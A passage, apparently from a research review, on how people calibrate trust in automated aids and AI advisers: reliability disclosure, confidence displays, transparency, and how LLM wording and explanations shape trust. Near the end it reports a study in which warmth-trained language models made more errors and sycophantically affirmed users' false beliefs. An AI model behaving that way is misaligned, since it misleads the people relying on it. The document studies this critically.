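| 80% | 0.31 | 95% | 38% |

In the bottom row, she shoots 38% of friends, but only a fifth of the silent figures are friends. She makes the wrong decision about 11% of the time, compared with 16% if she had kept the threshold at 1.00.

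An experimenter can calculate a participant's threshold from her hits and false alarms and compare it with the best one. Suppose 67% of the figures for which the aid stays silent are enemies, and the participant shoots 95% of those enemies and 38% of the friends. Her threshold is 0.31, which would suit an aid whose silence meant an enemy 80% of the time, so she is relying on the silence too much. If she were ignoring the silence, her threshold would be 1.00.

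The score depends on how heavily the experimenter weights each kind of error. If shooting a friend is four times as bad as sparing an enemy, the best threshold in the bottom row returns to 1.00. A participant who cared more about her own side than the scoring assumed would appear to rely on the aid too little.

### Telling people the reliability and drawing it

Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability for themselves. When the experimenters told them the true figure, their trust and reliance became appropriate. This is one of the clearest results supporting Lee and See's advice to show people how well automation performs, and the information needed no special format to have this effect.

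Bryant also reports that participants' beliefs about the aid's reliability correlated with their trust, and their trust with their reliance, but beliefs and reliance were not highly correlated. He takes this to mean that trust links the two. The pattern fits that account. If beliefs affected reliance only through trust, and each correlated with trust at 0.6, they would correlate with each other at only 0.36. But correlations cannot establish which came first, and a participant who had been relying on the aid may have reported more trust to be consistent with that behavior.

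In a second experiment, the researchers varied how participants activated the aid and the form of its feedback. These changes affected trust but generally not reliance, so a trust questionnaire would have detected an effect that made little difference to how people used the aid.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then studied the format of the reliability information. They compared a graphic that broke up and dimmed as reliability fell, much like the fading information sources in Montgomery and Sorkin's experiment, with a display that showed reliability as a proportion. They also varied whether the display combined reliability with the aid's identification of the target or kept the two apart. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately with the combined display. They were better at telling enemies from friends with the degrading graphic.

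The comparison between combined and separate displays is good evidence that format can matter, because participants could learn the aid's reliability from either. The graphic and the proportion differ more in the information they give, since nobody can read an exact figure from a dimmed shape. Surprisingly, the graphic improved people's sensitivity to the target even though it described the aid, perhaps because they could take it in without looking away for long. The combined display may have worked in a similar way, by directing attention so that participants could not easily read the identification and forget the reliability. If so, the format could have improved reliance without changing how much participants trusted the aid.

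A single reliability figure can also mislead, because it doesn't show which errors the aid makes. Suppose two aids each check 100 objects on the seabed, ten of which are mines. One finds every mine and gives 20 false alarms. The other misses all ten mines and gives ten false alarms. Both are 80% reliable, but when there is no alarm, a diver should trust only the first aid. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* therefore varied what participants in an underwater mine-detection task learned about the aid's false alarms and misses, which earlier research on disclosing reliability had not examined. In Lee and See's terms, this information would let participants' trust be specific to one kind of answer.

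### Confidence as a colour, a number or a chart

An operator cannot tell from an aid's overall reliability whether a particular answer is right. Many systems can estimate their confidence in each answer, and people respond to these estimates. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, varied both an aid's stated confidence and whether it was an expert or a novice in a target-detection experiment with 41 participants. Participants were more willing to comply with an expert aid that stated high confidence. Because "expert" is a category, their compliance may have been based as much on analogy as on evidence.

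Ingram, Moreton and colleagues, in *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier* (2021), compared several ways of showing confidence. Their 74 participants checked labels that a neural network had given to 160 images. The label was right for half the images, and the researchers cropped and blurred half of them to make the label harder to check. Each participant used four interfaces:

- one with no confidence information
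- one that coloured the label red, yellow or green
- one with a percentage
- one with a bar chart of the network's five likeliest labels

After each image, participants rated their trust from 0 to 100% and kept or replaced the label. Averaged over the four interfaces, the results were:

| Label and image | Trust | Labels kept |
|---|---|---|
| Right, clear | 72% | 87% |
| Right, obscured | 51% | 60% |
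| Wrong, obscured | 36% | 31% |
| Wrong, clear | 24% | 7% |

The interface had little effect on trust or on the share of labels kept. Average trust ranged from 45% with no confidence information to 47% with confidence shown as a percentage, and the difference was not statistically significant. The share of labels kept also ranged from 45% to 47%. The interface's effect on this share was just significant overall, but no two interfaces differed significantly.

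Ingram and colleagues predicted that confidence information would raise trust, but it did not. A general rise would have made calibration worse, because the network was right half the time and average trust was already 46%. It would have been more useful for trust to rise for correct labels and fall for wrong ones, particularly when the image was obscured and participants most needed help. The interfaces did not have that effect either.

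The researchers asked participants to rate their trust in the classifier over the whole experiment, but participants were probably rating the label in front of them. On clear images, their ratings differed by 48 points between right and wrong labels. If they were rating individual labels, they could judge each one by looking at the picture, and a confidence figure would have added little.

Participants still liked the extra information. Half preferred the bar chart, and only 7% preferred the interface without confidence information. They spent more time on each image with the bar chart (19.2 seconds against 16.4) but did not report a higher workload. A designer who chose by preference would therefore pick the slowest of the four interfaces, with no measurable improvement in trust.

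The formats also differed in content. The colour distinguished three levels, the percentage up to a hundred, and the bar chart also showed the runners-up. Lebiere and colleagues matched the content more closely in their visual search task. Participants learned the age of the data and the number of sensors behind an automated recommendation either from a line of text or from a group of circles, with one circle per sensor and brightness showing the data's age. The recommendation was always wrong if the data were more than 24 hours old or came from one sensor. This rule allows a fair comparison of formats, but it makes the task a poor test for blind faith because participants who followed the age and sensor information without question could never go wrong.

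*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* reports an experiment on another aspect of format, human likeness. Using a simulated periscope, ninety-eight students identified ships with advice from an aid called SAM, which was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. Meaningful communication helped the students match their trust to SAM's widely varying reliability, but superficial human features did not.

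### Showing an uncrewed vehicle's reasons

An operator can check a confidence figure only against the outcome. Designers of systems for uncrewed vehicles have also tried showing operators the reasons for an automated aid's recommendation. The operator typically manages several vehicles, and the aid recommends which one to send on a mission.

Many of these displays follow the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. It sorts information about an automated agent into three levels. The example in the right-hand column is invented.

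| Level | What the operator learns | An aid recommending a boat for a search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the agent is doing or proposing, and its goal | Send boat 2 to search the bay |
| 2 | The reasons and constraints behind it | Boat 1 is nearer, but too slow against the current |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain it is | Arrival in 18 minutes, or 30 if fog forms |

The second level partly resembles an ecological display, because the operator can compare the stated current with what she knows of the bay. But it shows only the constraints the aid used. If the aid left out a sandbank, its reasons will still look complete. An ecological display would show the sandbank whether or not the aid had included it.

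Researchers usually score correct use, which is accepting advice that is right, separately from correct rejection, which is turning down advice that is wrong. An operator who accepts everything from an aid that is right 65% of the time has perfect correct use, no correct rejections and an accuracy of 65%. A display that only made her more trusting could raise her correct use while lowering her correct rejection.

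Gegoff and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested an aid called the Recommender at 65% and 90% reliability. They did not tell participants these figures, but described the aid as "only reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable" and warned that it might miss or miscalculate the effect of environmental factors. The two conditions shared 75% of their trials, so harder missions are less likely to explain the results. Whenever the Recommender was unreliable, some of the information it displayed was wrong, and a fair test of trust requires participants to encounter such faults.

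Short (2026) reviews this and similar experiments in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*. In the one by Gegoff and colleagues, higher transparency made people more accurate and less likely to reject good advice, but only when the aid was less reliable. At 65% reliability, over a third of the recommendations need correcting, which leaves more room for improvement.

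A study at the University of Western Australia, *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), also had participants agree or disagree with advice about uncrewed vehicles. With higher transparency, they judged the advice more accurately, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the aid more. In contrast, the added information in Kunze's first uncertainty display for drivers took more effort to use. The rise in accuracy means participants were not just accepting more advice, right or wrong. The rise in trust is harder to interpret, because it is an improvement only if they had trusted the aid too little before.

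Ingram and colleagues describe an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues in which people trusted a robotic squad member more as it gave them more information about its motives and the outcomes it predicted. This trend did not continue in the condition with the most information.

### Telling people that their trust is wrong

A system that tracks someone's reliance could also intervene when that reliance seems misplaced. The Western Australian researchers used half their design to test this idea. Participants whose trust was inappropriate received a message to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not improve their accuracy or add to the benefit of transparency.

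Okamura and Yamada (2020) had more success in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*. Seventy online participants guided a simulated drone past 24 points on a road and looked for potholes. At each point they could inspect an image themselves or leave it to the drone. In good weather, the drone was right 88% of the time and participants inspecting manually were right 83% of the time. In a storm, the drone's accuracy fell to 50%, while theirs fell only to 79%. An indicator always showed the drone's current reliability, and the instructions gave the average success rate of manual inspection as about 75%.

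Okamura and Yamada infer trust from choice. A person who leaves a point to the drone must expect it to do better than she would, so they define overtrust as

trust > her own success rate > the drone's success rate

and undertrust as the reverse. When a participant made such a choice and had also made one at either of the previous two points, half of the groups saw the message "This choice might not be a good idea." The table gives the share of points that participants inspected by hand, for the groups that began in good weather.

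| | Good weather | Storm | Good weather again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator only | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Indicator and message | 19% | 50% | 22% |

People with only the indicator kept using the drone through the storm, although the screen showed that its reliability had fallen sharply. Those with the message switched to manual inspection much more often and switched back when the weather cleared. Their sensitivity to potholes fell from 1.46 to 1.29 in the storm, a smaller drop than the fall from 1.67 to 1.02 among people without the message. In the groups that began in the storm, people changed their behaviour in the right direction even without the message, but the change was larger with it.

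In principle, the message gave participants no new information, since they could have compared the indicator with the 75% they had read about. But it gave them the conclusion just after a bad choice, which makes it one of the better pieces of evidence that presentation matters when the information is already available. The Western Australian message may have failed because "Check the display carefully" leaves a person to find out what is wrong, whereas a comment on a choice between two options implies that she should take the other.

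The drone experiment is weaker evidence about trust because people can obey a message without changing their opinion of the drone. Someone who inspects potholes by hand in good weather because it is less boring would also count as undertrusting the drone. The definition misses some overtrust too. A participant who expects the drone to be right 70% of the time in the storm is 20 points too high, but the system will not flag her because she will still do the inspection herself, at 79% accuracy. Like the confidence bar in the car, the message would fail if the system did not detect the storm.

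### Does transparency calibrate trust or raise it?

Researchers cannot answer this question from a higher average trust rating, but they can come closer with experiments that vary both transparency and reliability. The invented figures below show three ways transparency might affect trust in a poor aid and a good one.

| | Trust in the 65% aid | Trust in the 90% aid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
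| High transparency raises all trust | 70% | 85% | 15 points |
| High transparency narrows the gap | 72% | 78% | 6 points |
| High transparency widens the gap | 62% | 86% | 24 points |

Only the last row shows better resolution. Short's review contains an example of each. Hussein and colleagues found in 2020 that transparency and reliability both raised trust, with no interaction between them, which matches the second row. Gegoff and colleagues and an unpublished study by Short's group both found that transparency reduced the effect of low reliability on trust, which matches the third row. Kaltenbach and Dolgov, in a 2017 study of a coffee-making process, found that transparency amplified the effect of reliability, which matches the last row. However, that study appeared only in conference proceedings, and it found that reliability by itself did not raise trust. In Lehman (2019), reliability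 raised trust and transparency had no effect.

The best-supported patterns are a general rise in trust and a narrower gap. The narrower gap may be partly justified, even though it looks like poor calibration, because trust depends on how helpful an aid is as well as how often it is right. An aid that is right 65% of the time and shows its reasons is more helpful than an equally accurate one that hides them, because the operator can catch some of its mistakes. Asking people how often the aid is right, as well as how much they trust it, would show whether they understood that it was more helpful but no more accurate, or simply thought better of it overall.

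Short also reports a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which separates routine work from situations where the automation failed. The figures are standardised effects of transparency, for which 0.8 conventionally counts as large.

| | Routine work | When automation failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Errors | −1.02 | −0.44 |

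Transparency reduced errors in both situations, but where the automation had failed, it reduced them less and raised trust and dependence more. If transparency mainly helped people see when to stop relying on automation, dependence should have fallen there (right-hand column). The comparison is rough because the two columns may draw on different studies and tasks, but it gives little support to the idea that transparency works by calibrating trust.

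Other reviews have found uneven gains in performance. Van de Merwe and colleagues concluded in 2022 that transparency improved performance overall, but that more of it was not necessarily better. Some of the studies they covered found no gain in accuracy, though none found a loss. But Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which more information about a model made people worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes.

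In Short's own experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, people decided whether to close a school because of snow. They saw a forecast that was 70% or 90% reliable, and some also saw the raw data behind it. In the first experiment, the forecast went wrong because weather is hard to predict, so the raw data agreed with it even when it was wrong. In the second, the forecasting algorithm made miscalculations, which the raw data could reveal. Transparency can expose an error in the automation's reasoning, but not a wrong conclusion that its data support.

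Participants trusted the forecasts highly with or without the raw data. Greater reliability raised trust, dependence and accuracy. Transparency tended to help most at 70% reliability, in line with the result for uncrewed vehicles, but Short describes this only as a trend.

People also tended to rely on the 90% forecast less than they should have. Someone who overrides such a forecast on a fifth of days, chosen at random, will be right 74% of the time instead of 90%. When an aid is this accurate, a display that encourages people to question each recommendation can make their decisions worse unless it also helps them identify the 10% that are wrong.

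## AI advisers: checkable recommendations and persuasive wording

Someone who sees the raw data behind a snow forecast can sometimes find a mistake in the forecaster's reasoning. This is harder with a learned model, software that has picked up statistical patterns from past examples. It may recommend approving a loan because the application resembles those of thousands of borrowers who repaid, without following any rule that a lender could look up. Many newer AI advisers also give their recommendations in sentences, so much of the display is text.

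Lee and See's proposal implies that people will judge an AI adviser's recommendations better if they have facts to check them against. It also implies that the wording of a recommendation can change people's trust, whether or not the recommendation is good, by affecting their reasoning, the category they put the adviser in, or their feelings.

### Domain knowledge beside a lending assistant

Murat Dikmen and Catherine Burns came closest to applying ecological interface design to an adviser of this kind. In *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (2022), they report an experiment in which non-experts invested in a simulator of peer-to-peer lending, where individuals lend money to strangers. An AI assistant advised all the participants, and some also had domain knowledge that expert decision makers had identified.

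Dikmen's University of Waterloo thesis, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 60 participants. One group saw the domain knowledge on a separate display, another got it from the assistant, and a third didn't receive it. Dikmen had earlier applied work domain analysis, the step that produces an abstraction hierarchy, to credit approval to find out what existing explanations of AI advice left out. An online study with 100 people found that adding the missing knowledge somewhat improved participants' view of the AI.

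An invented loan shows how such knowledge makes advice checkable. An investor can lend $1,000 for a year at 12% interest, and the borrower will repay either $1,120 or nothing. Her expected profit is

expected profit = chance of repayment × $1,120 − $1,000

so she breaks even if the chance of repayment is about 89%. The assistant recommends the loan. If she knows that 15% of similar borrowers default, she can work out that lending to them loses $48 on average. The assistant may have found something unusually good about this borrower, but she now has a reason to ask what it is. The formula is a constraint in the sense used for process plants, because it holds however the assistant reached its recommendation.

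Participants with domain knowledge relied less on the assistant when it was wrong. This is desirable, but they might have followed less of its advice overall, without becoming better at telling good advice from bad. In the table, an imaginary assistant is right about 75% of loans, and a good decision means following right advice or rejecting wrong advice.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Good decisions |
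|---|---|---|---|
| No domain knowledge | 85% | 60% | 74% |
| Participants reject only more wrong advice | 85% | 45% | 78% |
| They also reject a little more right advice | 80% | 45% | 74% |
| They become equally sceptical of all advice | 70% | 45% | 66% |

In the last three rows, people improve equally at rejecting wrong advice, yet good decisions rise, stay level or fall. Because the assistant is usually right, a small drop in how often people follow its good advice can cancel a large gain in how often they reject its wrong advice.

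Dikmen and Burns found that domain knowledge did not affect overall investing performance, which would fit the third row, but in the thesis Dikmen reports better task performance. Dikmen and Burns also report that participants with domain knowledge trusted the assistant less, while Dikmen describes the effect on perceptions of the AI as limited. Different measures could explain both discrepancies. The firmest finding, reported in both accounts, is that participants with domain knowledge relied less on wrong advice.

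Lower trust was an improvement only if participants had trusted the assistant too much before. The experiment is also stronger evidence about what to show than about how to show it, because in both accounts the benefit comes simply from having the knowledge.

### Why a learned model does not fit the hierarchy

A leak in a water tank breaks a constraint that the operator can see, but a learned model usually breaks no constraint when it gives bad advice. It multiplies and adds its stored numbers, called weights, the same way whether its recommendation is good or bad, and no known law requires the weights to balance when the advice is right.

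Designers can fill in the top of an abstraction hierarchy for a lending model with the model's purpose, which is to pick loans that borrowers will repay, and the bottom with its weights and training data. They have much less to put in the middle levels, where a plant's hierarchy lists functions such as heating and storing water. Without those levels, an investor can't trace a doubtful recommendation to its cause.

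Designers can apply ecological interface design to systems that aren't governed by physical laws. *Examining the Interface Design of Tidyverse* (2025) applies it to ggplot2, a software package for drawing statistical charts. The work domain of ggplot2 is a grammar, a set of rules for building any chart out of the same few parts. People wrote those rules, so a designer can learn them and make them visible. The paper notes that the method expects designers to understand the work domain comprehensively. The builders of a learned model lack much of that understanding, because they know every weight in it but mostly don't know what rules the weights amount to.

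Designers can show the limits that people have set on an AI model. Obolonkova (2025), in *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Transparency of Contrastivity of AI Algorithms*, built an ecological interface for a classifier that uses BERT, an early language model, to guess people's occupations from short texts about them. On the main display, each occupation is a point. Its horizontal position shows whether the data contain more men or women in that occupation, and its vertical position shows how much the classifier's accuracy differs between men and women. Dashed lines mark how much imbalance is tolerable, and a bold border marks occupations for which the classifier's reasons do not clearly favour its answer over the alternatives.

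A supervisor can see at a glance which occupations lie outside the lines. But the lines are intentional constraints, like a minimum safe altitude, so someone has to choose where to put them. Obolonkova flags some borderline occupations when the accuracy scores for men and women differ by at least 0.07, and warns that other models and data would need a different threshold. A point outside the lines means that the data contain too few men or women in that occupation, the classifier is less accurate for one of the two groups, or both. It does not show whether a particular guess is wrong, which a person needs to know when deciding whether to follow a single recommendation.

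People can check a recommendation by seeing whether it is consistent with the algorithm's other recommendations. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which researchers varied whether loan evaluators could see the main signals behind an algorithm's recommendation. Evaluators improved on the algorithm mainly by overriding it when they noticed that it was inconsistent. For example, an algorithm might count a long work history in one applicant's favour and against another with similar finances. Evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse. At their best, evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either alone.

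This is among the clearest evidence that people can tell an AI's good advice from its bad advice, because the benefit came from which recommendations they rejected, not how many. A contradiction works somewhat like a broken balance in a plant, since the evaluator can see, without knowing the right answer, that two things that should agree do not. Both checks miss consistent errors, whether from an algorithm or from a flow meter that always reads too high.

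*Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) recommends ecological interface design for systems that write text, code or other content. It suggests mapping the constraints of the work consistently onto cues in the interface and showing the key relationships on screen. It also suggests that AI should behave consistently with people's mental models, preferences and expectations, which can conflict with the other advice. An ecological display is supposed to correct a mistaken mental model by showing how the work domain really behaves, and an assistant that conforms to the mistake would hide it. Air traffic controllers encountered a version of this problem with machine-learned advice that imitated their own habits.

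Nobody appears to have published a user test of an ecological interface for a language model or an AI agent, although one may exist under another name. Obolonkova leaves experiments with users to future work. The evidence about assistants that give advice in words therefore concerns the second half of Lee and See's proposal, the three processes by which people come to trust automation.

### Explanations that people count instead of checking

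An explanation seems to suit the analytic process, because it gives a person reasons to examine. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether people use explanations this way. Their preregistered experiment had 752 participants, whose pay depended on their decisions. Participants had information that the AI lacked, called unique human knowledge. A lender might know that the main employer in an applicant's town is about to close. An AI trained on past applications can't take this into account, so the lender should override it when the closure matters.

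Participants trusted the AI more and agreed with it more when they saw its reasoning, whether brief or extensive. They also made less use of information that only they had. Chen and colleagues describe the displayed reasoning as a persuasive heuristic, meaning that people treated the presence of reasons as a sign of good advice. In Lee and See's terms, the reasoning was intended for the analytic process but worked by analogy, because the AI seemed like a good adviser when it gave reasons, as good advisers usually can.

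In the lending experiment by Dikmen and Burns, people relied less on wrong advice when they were given facts from outside the assistant, whereas Chen and colleagues found that people agreed with the AI more when they were given more of its own argument. The tasks and participants differed, so the contrast is only suggestive. A plausible reason for it is that facts about similar borrowers can count against a recommendation, while an AI's stated reasons nearly always support it.

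Some researchers have tried to protect people's own judgement with a two-step procedure, in which a person decides alone, then sees the AI's advice and may change her mind. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) used this procedure for loan approvals to study whether people do better when they can question an AI about its reasons in conversation.

The two-step procedure also improves the measurement of reliance. Suppose a lender's final decisions match the AI's advice on 80 of 100 applications. If she decides only after seeing the advice, nobody can tell how many of those 80 decisions she would have made without it. If she also records a decision beforehand, the record might show that she initially agreed with the AI on 60 applications and switched to its answer on 20 of the other 40. Her agreement rate is 80%, but her switch rate, which measures how often the advice changed her decision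 when she initially disagreed, is 50%.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) compared the two procedures, with and without explanations, and measured agreement, switching and trust ratings separately. They found no evidence that deciding first reduces overreliance (accepting wrong recommendations). Forming an opinion first may not help a person who has little reason to believe that opinion. The lender in the earlier example would keep her view because she knew about the factory, not because she entered her answer before reading the AI's.

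### Confidence in the model and confidence in its words

A language model produces text one piece at a time by assigning a probability to each possible next piece. When it answers a multiple-choice question, the probability it gives to its chosen letter serves as a measure of its confidence. Users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the model's confidence the text conveys to users in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

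The researchers recruited 301 people and gave each 40 questions, along with a model's answer and explanation for each question. Participants estimated the chance that the answer was right. For multiple-choice questions, which covered subjects from school to professional level, they then gave their own answer. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of the model's confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations.

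Two scores compare these estimates with the truth. Expected calibration error sorts the estimates into bands, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bands. It resembles the average error calculated earlier for Anna and Ben, the two drivers with the imperfect aid. (The bands have to be narrow. If one band contained both Anna's 75% and her 80%, her errors in rain and dry weather would cancel and she would appear perfectly calibrated.)

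The other score, the area under the curve (AUC), measures discrimination. It is the probability that the person had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Anna and Ben would both score about 0.75, if ties count as half, because each trusts the aid more in dry weather. The AUC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it doesn't reflect that Anna's estimate drops by five points in the rain and Ben's by 35.

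The models' own confidence was much better calibrated than the participants' confidence in them. With multiple-choice questions, people generally believed the models were right more often than they were. The AUC showed a gap as well:

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
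| GPT-4o (mini version), short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models contained usable information about which answers to doubt, but their explanations conveyed little of it. For the multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues first recorded the model's most likely answer and then asked the model to explain it, which helps show why. The model would have produced an argument for a different answer if that one had been the most likely, so a fluent argument is almost no evidence that the answer is right. Newer models answer more such questions correctly, but a higher success rate does not by itself help a person identify the remaining errors.

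In the second experiment, 179 people read responses worded to say that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer, with a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants' confidence closely followed the stated level of certainty. They were also more confident when given a short explanation than none, and more confident still when given a long one.

The extra length raised trust but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test moderately favoured no difference. Length acts much like the detailed pictures and formal photographs that Lee and See reviewed in 2004. A long answer resembles what an expert would write, but a model can easily produce one on any subject.

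Expressed uncertainty could do better if the wording follows the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this with their existing data by keeping only the estimates from cases where the wording happened to match, such as "not sure" on a question where the model's confidence was low. The gaps in calibration and discrimination then narrowed for all three models. In these cases the wording changed with capability, like the symbol that fades when foam builds up in a tank.

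This is evidence of better discrimination, with two reservations. Each participant saw a mix of matching and mismatching explanations, so none of them used an assistant whose wording was reliably honest. In everyday use, they might learn to rely on honest wording more, or stop noticing it. The result also depends on the model's confidence predicting whether it is correct, and with an AUC of about 0.75, the model still makes many errors with confidence.

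Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge the model better, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. Across both multiple-choice experiments, participants using GPT-3.5 were right 51% of the time and the model 52%; with PaLM 2, participants were right 45% of the time and the model 47%. Participants chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time.

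The multiple-choice format explains much of this. If a model is only 40% sure of its answer, the other three options share the remaining 60%, or 20% each. A person with no knowledge of the subject should still choose the model's answer, however doubtful it sounds. Knowing that advice is weak helps someone who can do something else, such as look the answer up, ask a colleague or decline the loan. The experiment offered no such alternative, so it can't show whether honest wording would improve decisions when people have one.

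### Advisers judged by their category

People also judge advice by who or what gives it. The University of Auckland's *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (2024) describes a study in which 3,600 people in the United States imagined receiving stock market advice from a human expert, an AI, or a human working with an AI. People were generally less likely to follow the advice if they knew AI had been involved, though their reactions varied with who they were and what they knew about AI.

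A later study had a similar result: participants consistently rated human advisers as more competent than AI advisers at solving their problems, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Both findings concern only how much people trusted the advisers. Neither study varied the quality of the advice, so a preference for human advisers might be well founded or a prejudice.

The financial studies asked people to compare kinds of adviser, and people said they trusted AI less than human experts. Steyvers and colleagues asked about one particular answer with an argument attached, and found that people were overconfident in the language model's answers. Both findings may hold, because a person can have a low opinion of AI in general and still find a particular paragraph convincing. If so, a general warning that AI makes mistakes would lower her overall trust but do little to increase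 its specificity, because it would not tell her which paragraph to doubt.

People can also categorize an adviser by its style. In Spain and Bliss's target-detection experiment, people complied more readily with an aid described as an expert. A language model can give the impression of expertise without such a description, because it can adopt the vocabulary and assurance of a doctor or a lawyer, and it can do so equally well when it is wrong. A lender can learn something about a colleague's training from their correct use of technical terms, but the same terms from a language model are weak evidence that its advice on a particular loan is sound.

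### Warm models and what warmth does to accuracy

Lee and See thought designers had done the least work on the feeling process. Developers of AI assistants now work on it directly by training models to sound caring and friendly. In the 2004 account, such surface features might raise trust without changing the quality of the automation. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, found that this training can make the model itself less reliable.

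Researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and language models and had each model reply rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content. They then trained five models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, and tested the original and warm models on questions with known answers. The original models made errors on between 4% and 35% of questions, depending on the task. The table shows the average increase in error rate after training.

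| Type of question | Extra errors in warm models |
|---|---|
| Medical reasoning | 8.6 points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.2 points |
| Trivia | 4.9 points |

Across all tasks, warmth training raised the chance of an error by 7.4 percentage points, though the abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. The gap between the warm models and the originals grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned that she was sad, and to 11 points when she stated a false belief with her question, such as that London is the capital of France. Researchers call the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes sycophancy.

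Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused the drop in accuracy. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on one test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Warm replies were shorter, but controlling for length hardly changed the result. The strongest evidence came from training two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did nearly as well as the originals or better. When the researchers instructed models to be warm instead of training them to be, accuracy also fell, but by less and not as consistently.

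If making an assistant warmer lowers its accuracy, users can end up overtrusting it even if their trust does not change. Suppose a user correctly believes that an assistant is right 80% of the time. Its developer then makes it warmer, and its accuracy falls to about 73%. If her trust does not change, she overtrusts it by about seven points. If the friendly tone also persuades her that it is right 85% of the time, the gap is about 12 points, with about seven from the drop in accuracy and five from the persuasion.

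Warmth also misleads her about the assistant's purpose. A kind reply suggests that the assistant is on her side, which in a person would be some reason to expect honest advice. But the training that gave these models a kind tone also made them more likely to confirm her mistakes. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), which presents the published version of the study, gives the example of asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models will say that the claim is a hoax, but a warm one may instead call coughing an interesting response and avoid a clear answer.

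Steyvers and colleagues' remedy, matching a model's wording to its confidence, depends on "I am not sure" meaning that the model's internal confidence is low. A model trained to be agreeable might instead express doubt because the user seems attached to a false belief, or certainty because she seems to want reassurance. None of these studies tested that possibility, but a developer who adopted honest wording would have to check that warmth training had not undone it.

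Agreeable advice isn't always more influential. MIT researcher So told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that off-the-shelf language models have a weaker effect on people's financial misconceptions partly because they tend to reinforce what users already believe. Systems designed to correct these misconceptions could do so durably. A sycophantic assistant may leave a user's opinions unchanged while making her more confident in them. A researcher who counted only how many people changed their minds would miss this harm.

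Ibrahim and colleagues tested models, not people, so their results show the loss of accuracy but not how warmth affects trust. The evidence on trust is more limited. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) studied people using an AI for financial decisions and found that how human-like they thought it was was related to how much they trusted it and how risky they judged the decision to be. Participants reported all three in a single session, answering the trust questions last. The paper cautions against strong causal claims, since people who already trusted AI may have been more inclined to see it as human. In the earlier simulated-periscope experiment, which did manipulate human likeness, superficial human features did not improve the match between trust and the aid's reliability.

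A direct test would show people the same right and wrong answers in both a warm and a plain tone. If warmth only raised trust, confidence would rise equally for right and wrong answers, and the AUC would not change. If warmth also distracted people from the content, the AUC would fall. The rewritten conversations that Ibrahim and colleagues used for training already contain the same replies in both tones.
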